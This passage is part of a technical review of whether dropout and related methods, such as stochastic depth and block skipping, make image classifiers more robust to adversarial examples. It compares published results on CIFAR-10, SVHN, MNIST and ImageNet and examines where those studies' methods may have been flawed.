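Several later methods prevent the same collapse. Gradient alignment penalises the network when its input gradient changes direction between nearby points, and another method picks the FGSM step size for each image. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the collapse to tiny, fragile input gradients. It reports that its method prevents the collapse without the significant extra training time that most earlier fixes need.

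Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Propagation is Better*, use a relative of dropout and get a speed-up from it. They skip whole residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), as stochastic depth does. At each iteration they pick which blocks to keep and compute the FGSM perturbation on that smaller network, which takes less work. Block $\ell$ of $L$ is skipped with probability

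$$\frac{\ell}{L}\,(1 - p_{\min}),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the chance of keeping the last block, initially 0.5. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so at first the earliest is skipped about 6% of the time, the last 50%, and the average block 28%. As training goes on, the method keeps more of the blocks. Like Vivek and Babu's schedule, it therefore drops the most at the start.

Jia and colleagues compared the methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

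| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 83.82 | 0.00 | 51 |
| FGSM with chosen step sizes | 90.29 | 37.15 | 76 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 84.43 | 42.63 | 178 |
| FGSM with dropout | 82.01 | 43.17 | 51 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.83 | 43.81 | 77 |
| FGSM with sampled subnetworks | 84.06 | 44.84 | 45 |

Dropout holds up well here. It matches gradient alignment in less than a third of the time, and AutoAttack is a harder test than the seven-step PGD that Vivek and Babu used for their CIFAR-10 table. Two details are odd, however. Jia and colleagues describe the dropout method as a fixed dropping strategy, so they may have run it without lowering the rate. The method's clean accuracy also matches, to two decimal places, the one Vivek and Babu reported for a much larger network, which could be a coincidence or a copied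 figure. By 2023 the dropout method was an older baseline, and it trailed by less than two points.

Jia and colleagues also tested the decline in skipping. With the skipping probabilities held constant, accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.64%, against 44.84% when they fell over time. This supports Vivek and Babu's idea of starting high and easing off. Some of the difference is just computation, because a network that keeps skipping blocks gets less training (41 minutes against 45). When Jia and colleagues gave what seems to be ordinary stochastic depth the full 45 minutes, its best checkpoint reached 43.34%, two points behind theirs. (Their introduction puts the training time at 70% of that of FGSM with a random start, but 45 minutes is 88% of 51.)

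In their ImageNet experiments, FGSM training with a random start collapsed to 0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, while training sampled subnetworks, which skip some blocks, kept 13.43%. At 2/255, FGSM training did not collapse and scored 48.67%, compared with 48.90% for sampled subnetworks. Skipping blocks therefore seems to help mainly by keeping single-step training from collapsing, and adds little when that training would have worked anyway.

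### The late decline in PGD training

PGD training rarely collapses like this, but it can lose robustness more slowly as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising while robust test accuracy fell, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

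Their remedy is early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. They then tried other common remedies with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy percentages.

| Remedy | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1 | 53.3 |
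| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Extra images labelled by another network | 52.9 | 59.8 |

Rice and colleagues did not test dropout. The most similar method in the table is cutout, which blanks out a section of each training image, much like input dropout applied to one patch. Cutout reduced the decline to about two points but didn't beat early stopping, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, did about the same. Only the extra images raised the peak substantially.

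*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) also found that the decline disappears when training includes 500,000 extra images. This is strong evidence that the decline is due to overfitting, which would make dropout reasonable to try. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) argues instead that the training attack becomes too weak as the network adapts to it. It measured a growing gap between five-step and twenty-step PGD during training, a milder version of what happens with FGSM. Both explanations could be correct, but dropout would be a less natural remedy for a weak attack.

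Weight averaging is another candidate. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) repeatedly replaces the network's weights during training with an average of their earlier values. Dropout also approximates an average over many networks, so the two methods may have some of the same effects.

The most direct test of dropout is in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues. They trained wide residual networks with and without dropout, using a rate of 0.5 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Besides PGD training and TRADES, they used robust self-training, which adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Training accuracy is calculated by adding the reported gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy.

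| Images | Training method | Training images: no dropout | Training images: dropout | Test images: no dropout | Test images: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD training | 79.9 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| SVHN | Robust self-training | 87.4 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| SVHN | TRADES, weaker penalty | 87.7 | 70.3 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| SVHN | TRADES, stronger penalty | 82.0 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 93.5 | 87.1 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
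| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training | 85.3 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, weaker penalty | 94.3 | 84.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, stronger penalty | 91.2 | 78.8 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

Yang and colleagues stress that dropout narrowed the gap between training and test adversarial accuracy for every method, but a network can narrow that gap just by getting worse on its training images. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered training accuracy by six points without improving test accuracy. With robust self-training, it lowered training accuracy by 12 points and test accuracy by 1.5. Dropout did raise test accuracy on SVHN, and with TRADES on both datasets, by 2.4 to 8 points. Clean test accuracy rose in every case.

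They also trained an SVHN network without any adversarial examples. Its accuracy under PGD was 2.66% without dropout and 1.52% with it. The same dropout rate that added almost four points to PGD training did not help on its own, as one would expect if dropout only supports a method that already works.

All of these figures come from single runs, and Yang and colleagues used no weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the strength of weight decay noticeably changes robust accuracy even when clean accuracy stays the same. Adding weight decay might therefore have provided some of the same benefit as dropout.

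They also did not combine dropout with early stopping. Their best CIFAR-10 network, with both dropout and TRADES, reached 52.3%, while Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training with early stopping. The two setups differ in several ways, but the comparison makes it hard to recommend dropout as a substitute for early stopping. Dropout might still help when combined with early stopping, but a large gain seems unlikely, because Rice and colleagues found that adding regularisers to early stopping usually helped little.

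### Vision transformers and recent recipes

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention blocks to pass information between them, which gives dropout-like methods new parts to mask. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes two such methods for the warm-up phase of adversarial training. Attention Random Dropping masks the gradients from randomly chosen attention blocks, and Perturbation Random Masking removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. The paper reports that both make the trained network more robust. Neither is dropout in the usual sense, because they mask gradients or parts of the perturbation. Using them as a warm-up puts the most randomness at the start of training, as Vivek and Babu's schedule and subnetwork sampling also do.

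*Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) compares three versions of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. One has no stochastic depth, one skips layers with a probability that rises linearly with depth, and one uses a custom rule for how that probability depends on depth.

| Stochastic depth | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
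| Linear | 89.27 | 44.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 and 24.1 |
| Custom | 90.88 | 49.2 | 33.1 | 32.1 and 31.1 |

The network without stochastic depth scored 91.0% on clean images and was less robust than the networks with either rule. The custom rule gained about seven points over the linear one under the stronger attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. All three measures of how far the output moves when the input changes slightly were also lower with the custom rule. However, it needed far less computation, which suggests that it skips many more layers, so the gain may come from skipping more layers rather than from choosing better which ones to skip. The clean accuracy is well above the 84% or so that Jia and colleagues got from adversarial training at 8/255, so these robust accuracies can't be compared directly with theirs.

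A gain like this might also shrink in a stronger training recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from heavily pre-trained networks, adds strong data augmentation and trains adversarially for 50 epochs. In this setup, changing weight decay from its default of 0.05 in either direction did not improve robustness. Doubling label smoothing (which softens the target labels) from 0.1 to 0.2 raised robustness by 0.2 points for a vision transformer and lowered it by 0.2 points for a convolutional network. If dropout works mainly as another regulariser, it would probably add just as little to this recipe. Yang and colleagues measured their gains in a much simpler recipe, where almost any regulariser could have helped.

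## How results depend on dropout rate, placement, architecture and training

Few of the studies covered so far ran the same test, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. Unless otherwise noted, the networks in the table were trained without adversarial examples and tested with dropout off.

| Study | Network and data | Dropout rate and placement | Test | Matched network without dropout | Result with dropout |
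|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ai | Five forecasting models; prices, reservoir, weather | 0.3, covariates | Noisy, shifted or missing covariates | Yes | Large gains on prices, mixed elsewhere |
| Kurosawa | CEPHALON; sensor recordings | 0.2, input channels | Lost sensors, noise | Yes | Large gains |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout; MNIST | Rate not given | FGSM, 0.25 | No | 89.4% error |
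| elShehaby and Matrawy | One to five hidden layers; network traffic | 0.5 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | Yes | No clear difference |
| Dhillon and colleagues | ResNet-20; CIFAR-10 | Several rates, every ReLU layer | FGSM, up to 64/255 | Yes, but with shorter training | No gain |
| Sardar and colleagues | One layer of 20 units; MNIST | 0.035 to 0.05, hidden layer | FGSM, 0.05 to 0.3 | Yes | Small gain, decline at higher rates |
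| Ke and colleagues | ResNet-18; Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 | Rate not given | FGSM, BIM, PGD | Yes | Worse on Fashion-MNIST, slightly better on CIFAR-100 |
| Ge and colleagues | Small convolutional network on MNIST; 28-layer residual networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 0.5 on MNIST, 0.1 on the others | C&W (L2) | Yes | Worse on MNIST, equal or slightly better on the others |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-18; CIFAR-10 | 0 to 0.9 | FGSM, about eight times the usual budget | Yes | At most 0.14 points better |
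| Wang and colleagues | Four convolutional and two dense layers; MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 to 0.7 in training, up to 0.7 in use, first dense layer | Targeted FGSM, JSMA, C&W | Yes | Little gain against C&W and JSMA until the masks are on |
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST classifier | 0.2 in training, 0.6 in use | PGD, 0.3 | Yes | Accuracy up from 0% to 36% with one mask |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Residual networks; CIFAR-10, traffic signs | Up to 0.9, pixels, in training and use | PGD, gradients averaged over ten masks | Compared different rates | More robust at higher rates |
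| Goel | MNIST classifier | 0.45, 0.03 and 0.075 on three layers, in use | FGSM, 0.1 | No | 79% accuracy, against 23% |
| Vivek and Babu | Small convolutional network; MNIST | 0.8 falling to 0, all hidden layers | PGD, 0.3, after FGSM training | Yes, but with different training images | Accuracy up from 0.2% to 88.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-18; CIFAR-10 | Skipped residual blocks | AutoAttack, 8/255, after FGSM training | Yes | Accuracy up from 0% to 44.8% |
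| Yang and colleagues | Wide residual networks; SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 on SVHN, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.031, after adversarial training | Yes | From 1.6 points worse to 8 points better |

### What the comparisons can separate

Some teams changed only one condition, so their results show that it matters. Wang and colleagues attacked the same network with its masks on and off, and the C&W attack failed only with the masks on. Dropout helped Yang and colleagues' SVHN networks in PGD training but not in ordinary training.

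The benefit of dropout also depends on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, training-only dropout helped against FGSM but hardly at all against JSMA. Their large FGSM gain on CIFAR-10 looks doubtful because they appear to have used a perturbation budget of 0.25 (about 64/255), the same as on MNIST. Dhillon and colleagues found that perturbations of this size reduced all their networks to nearly chance accuracy. A network that guesses at random among ten classes picks the attacker's target about 10% of the time, so a low attack success rate could reflect guessing rather than robustness.

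The effect of the dropout rate is harder to isolate, because studies that used different rates usually also used different networks and data. Results look somewhat better at rates of 0.1 or below than at 0.5. Even when the model and the test are fixed, the best rate can depend on the data, as it did in the covariate results for prices and weather.

Equal rates also don't mean equal noise. If $n$ units contribute equally to a sum, dropout gives the sum a relative standard deviation of

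$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{(1-q)\,n}}.$$

If all units contribute equally, a dropout rate of 0.05 in a layer of 20 units produces relative noise of about 5%. A layer of 1,024 units needs a rate of about 0.73 to produce the same relative noise. Units rarely contribute equally, so this is only a rough guide to comparing rates between narrow and wide layers.

Results conflict on whether keeping dropout on at inference improves robustness. Dhillon and colleagues attacked networks trained with dropout and found no gain, whether dropout was on or off at inference. They suspect that dropout training makes the network compute similar functions under every mask, in which case not knowing the mask would not hinder an attacker much. When they added dropout at low rates to a network trained without it, the network was about as accurate as the undefended one under small perturbations, but its accuracy dropped very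 quickly under larger ones.

Wang and colleagues' large gains may therefore come from their attack, which, unlike Dhillon and colleagues', doesn't seem to have averaged gradients over masks. But the studies also differ in the type of attack, the number of layers with dropout, and whether the network averaged its output over several passes. Running both attacks on both networks would show which difference matters.

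*ROBY* (2020), which proposes a robustness measure based on decision boundaries, also reports that small convolutional networks were less robust with dropout layers than without them on three datasets. It attributes this to the networks without dropout having more neurons, but that can't be right if dropout was off during the attacks, because both versions then have the same neurons. Attacks still succeeded 94% of the time on one of the networks without dropout, so the greater robustness meant little in practice.

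### Input, dense and convolutional layers

Dropping single activations removes less information in a convolutional layer than in a dense one, because neighbouring convolutional activations are computed from overlapping pixels. With a 3×3 filter, two adjacent positions share six of their nine pixels. If the filter's weights were all equal, adjacent outputs would have a correlation of 2/3 even on random noise, and a higher one on photographs, which are smoother. At a correlation of 0.9, an activation accounts for 81% of its neighbour's variance. With a dropout rate of 0.5, all eight neighbours of a dropped activation are also dropped in only one of every 256 passes on average, so the next layer can usually recover most of the lost information from the neighbours that remain. Channel dropout prevents this by removing the whole feature map.

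Pixels are redundant in the same way. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted 90% of the input values, clean accuracy on traffic signs fell by only about 4%. Deeper networks did better with the same share deleted. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network scored 75.2% and a 56-layer network scored 79.4%.

Vivek and Babu tested placement most directly, using an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one dense hidden layer of 1,024 units. With FGSM training, dropout after all three layers made the network much more robust to PGD than dropout after the dense layer alone. With ordinary training, neither placement helped significantly at any dropout rate they tried. So the benefit of dropout after convolutional layers seems to depend on adversarial training, at least in this network.

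But no version had dropout in the convolutional layers alone. The better version had dropout in three layers instead of one, and used channel dropout in two of them, so the test can't separate the effect of where dropout is placed from the effect of the total amount.

*PLACE dropout* (2021) tests individual positions in more detail, but for a different kind of robustness, the ability to recognise objects in image styles missing from the training data. A ResNet has four groups of residual blocks, and channel dropout after any one of the first three improved accuracy. Choosing among those three positions at random worked best, with 84.51% accuracy, 2.87 points above the baseline. Adding the fourth position made the result worse. The paper suggests that the randomness of dropout causes this and that more careful guidance could fix it. Another possible reason is that the network has few layers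 left after the fourth group to compensate for missing features.

Wang and colleagues used dropout only in the first dense layer, because dropout usually goes near the output. Even with dropout left on at test time, the convolutional layers have no randomness, so an attacker could try to make their output resemble that of an image from another class. The gradients for this attack would contain no noise from the dropout masks. If the two outputs were similar enough, the network would predict the wrong class under most masks.

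### Dropout before batch normalization

During training, batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which the finished network uses instead. When dropout comes before batch normalization, those averages are computed from inputs that contain dropout noise, which is absent from the finished network's inputs.

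Let a unit's output have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ over the data. With the usual scaling, dropout leaves the mean alone and changes the variance to

$$v + \frac{q}{1-q}\,(v + \mu^2).$$

For a ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the output has a mean $\mu$ of about 0.40 and a variance $v$ of about 0.34. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 raises the variance to 0.84. Once dropout is off, the variance returns to 0.34, but batch normalization still divides by $\sqrt{0.84}$, so the normalized output has a standard deviation of 0.64 instead of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.96. Batch normalization then adds a learned constant, which doesn't shrink with the signal, so the mismatch can change the network's decisions.

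This could be one reason high rates do worse in residual networks, which normally use batch normalization throughout. It also complicates comparisons between masks on and masks off, because turning the masks off both removes the randomness and disturbs the normalization. Engineers can avoid the problem by using dropout only after the last normalization layer, or by recomputing the running averages with dropout off. Ending dropout well before training ends should also give the averages time to adjust.

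Normalization can affect robustness even without dropout. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 turns a change of 0.01 into one of 0.1, unless a learned scale factor compensates. Partly for this reason, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, replaced group normalization in a vision transformer with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They report more stable training, but don't measure how much this change contributed to robustness. Morcos and colleagues' finding in favour of batch normalization came from removing units rather than altering inputs.

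### Dropout in a certified transformer

There is little evidence on dropout in transformers. Skipping layers did better in the earlier comparison of stochastic depth, while Liang and colleagues' test of dropout was uninformative. Menon and colleagues tested a range of dropout rates, but their model's main robustness score is a mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits the change in any class score to $L$ times the L2 size of the input change. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ therefore can't overturn a lead of more than $2L\epsilon$. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a lead that large, and it's a lower bound on robust accuracy. Menon and colleagues used an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14.

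When a model with 21 million parameters was trained at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, clean accuracy was lowest at 0.6, but verified accuracy was highest at that rate and decreased with the dropout rate. Taken at face value, this result supports using heavy dropout.

However, they also multiply the model's Lipschitz constant by $1-q$ when they compute the guarantee, and they attribute the result to this step. The factor is 0.9 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.4 at a rate of 0.6. Suppose the calculation without this factor guarantees an image against perturbations up to 0.10, which is less than verification requires. The factor raises this limit to 0.11 at the lower rate, which is still not enough, and to 0.25 at the higher rate, which is. The image would count as verified only at the higher rate, even if the two models had identical weights.

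The adjustment may not be valid. It would make sense for the original version of dropout, which scaled the trained network down by $1-q$. But Menon and colleagues used PyTorch, whose standard dropout layer doesn't do this. If they used that layer, dropout doesn't make the trained network less sensitive than its weights imply, so the adjusted guarantee is too strong.

An actual attack would help settle this, because its success doesn't depend on the adjustment. Menon and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their main models, and the CIFAR-10 model kept 65.0% accuracy, consistent with its verified accuracy of 63.2%. But their dropout sweep reports only clean and verified accuracy, and doesn't include a rate of zero. If accuracy under AutoAttack at a dropout rate of 0.6 were below the verified accuracy, the guarantee would be wrong.

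They also varied the batch size, the number of examples in each weight update, and found that it affected accuracy more than the dropout rate or the learning rate did. A batch size of 128 gave the best clean and verified accuracy, and 2,048 gave the worst.

### Learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size

Differences in other training settings could hide or imitate an effect of dropout. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time. They did not vary dropout, so their results are useful only as a comparison.

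They tested two attacks that don't use the network's weights, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first transferred adversarial images from ten other networks trained with default settings. The second was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Learning rate | Clean images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
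| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

Lowering the learning rate made the network much more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. Across all experiments, a lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. Both figures come from groups of networks that each trained on a separate part of the data and averaged their outputs. For the single network, the largest differences were 49 and 16 points. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but cut accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

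Zimmer and Karame attribute the trade-off to smoothness, meaning how little the loss curves as the input changes. High learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima, and in their measurements networks trained this way were also smoother with respect to the input. A smooth network usually needs a larger perturbation before it makes an error, which makes query attacks harder. But the attacker's own networks are typically smooth as well, so their gradients point in similar directions to the target's and the perturbations transfer. At low learning rates, the gradients of the target and the attacker's network were almost unrelated.

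The query attack reduced the network in the first row to 13%, so its 48% in the table does not show that adversarial perturbations have become rare. A white-box attack would probably reduce it further. An attacker who guessed the unusual learning rate could also train the other networks with it.

The settings also interact. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations for one that does well against both transfer and query attacks. The best single network had 51% accuracy under transfer attacks, 30% under query attacks and 87% on clean inputs. Its learning rate of 0.13 would have made it very vulnerable to transfer attacks at the default settings, but it also used a larger batch and much weaker weight decay. Adversarial training did far better, with about 69% accuracy under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks.

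Differences this large are a problem for the dropout studies. Dhillon and colleagues reduced the learning rate at different times for their networks with and without dropout, and the effect they were looking for was probably only a few percentage points. The type of attack matters just as much. Weaker weight decay also helped against transfer attacks, so dropout, which adds regularisation, might make those attacks easier. Ge and colleagues found that networks with plain dropout were among the most vulnerable to transfer attacks, which would fit this explanation, but their networks with no defence were vulnerable too. Testing it would require changing only the dropout rate and attacking every network by transfer, by queries and with full access to its weights.
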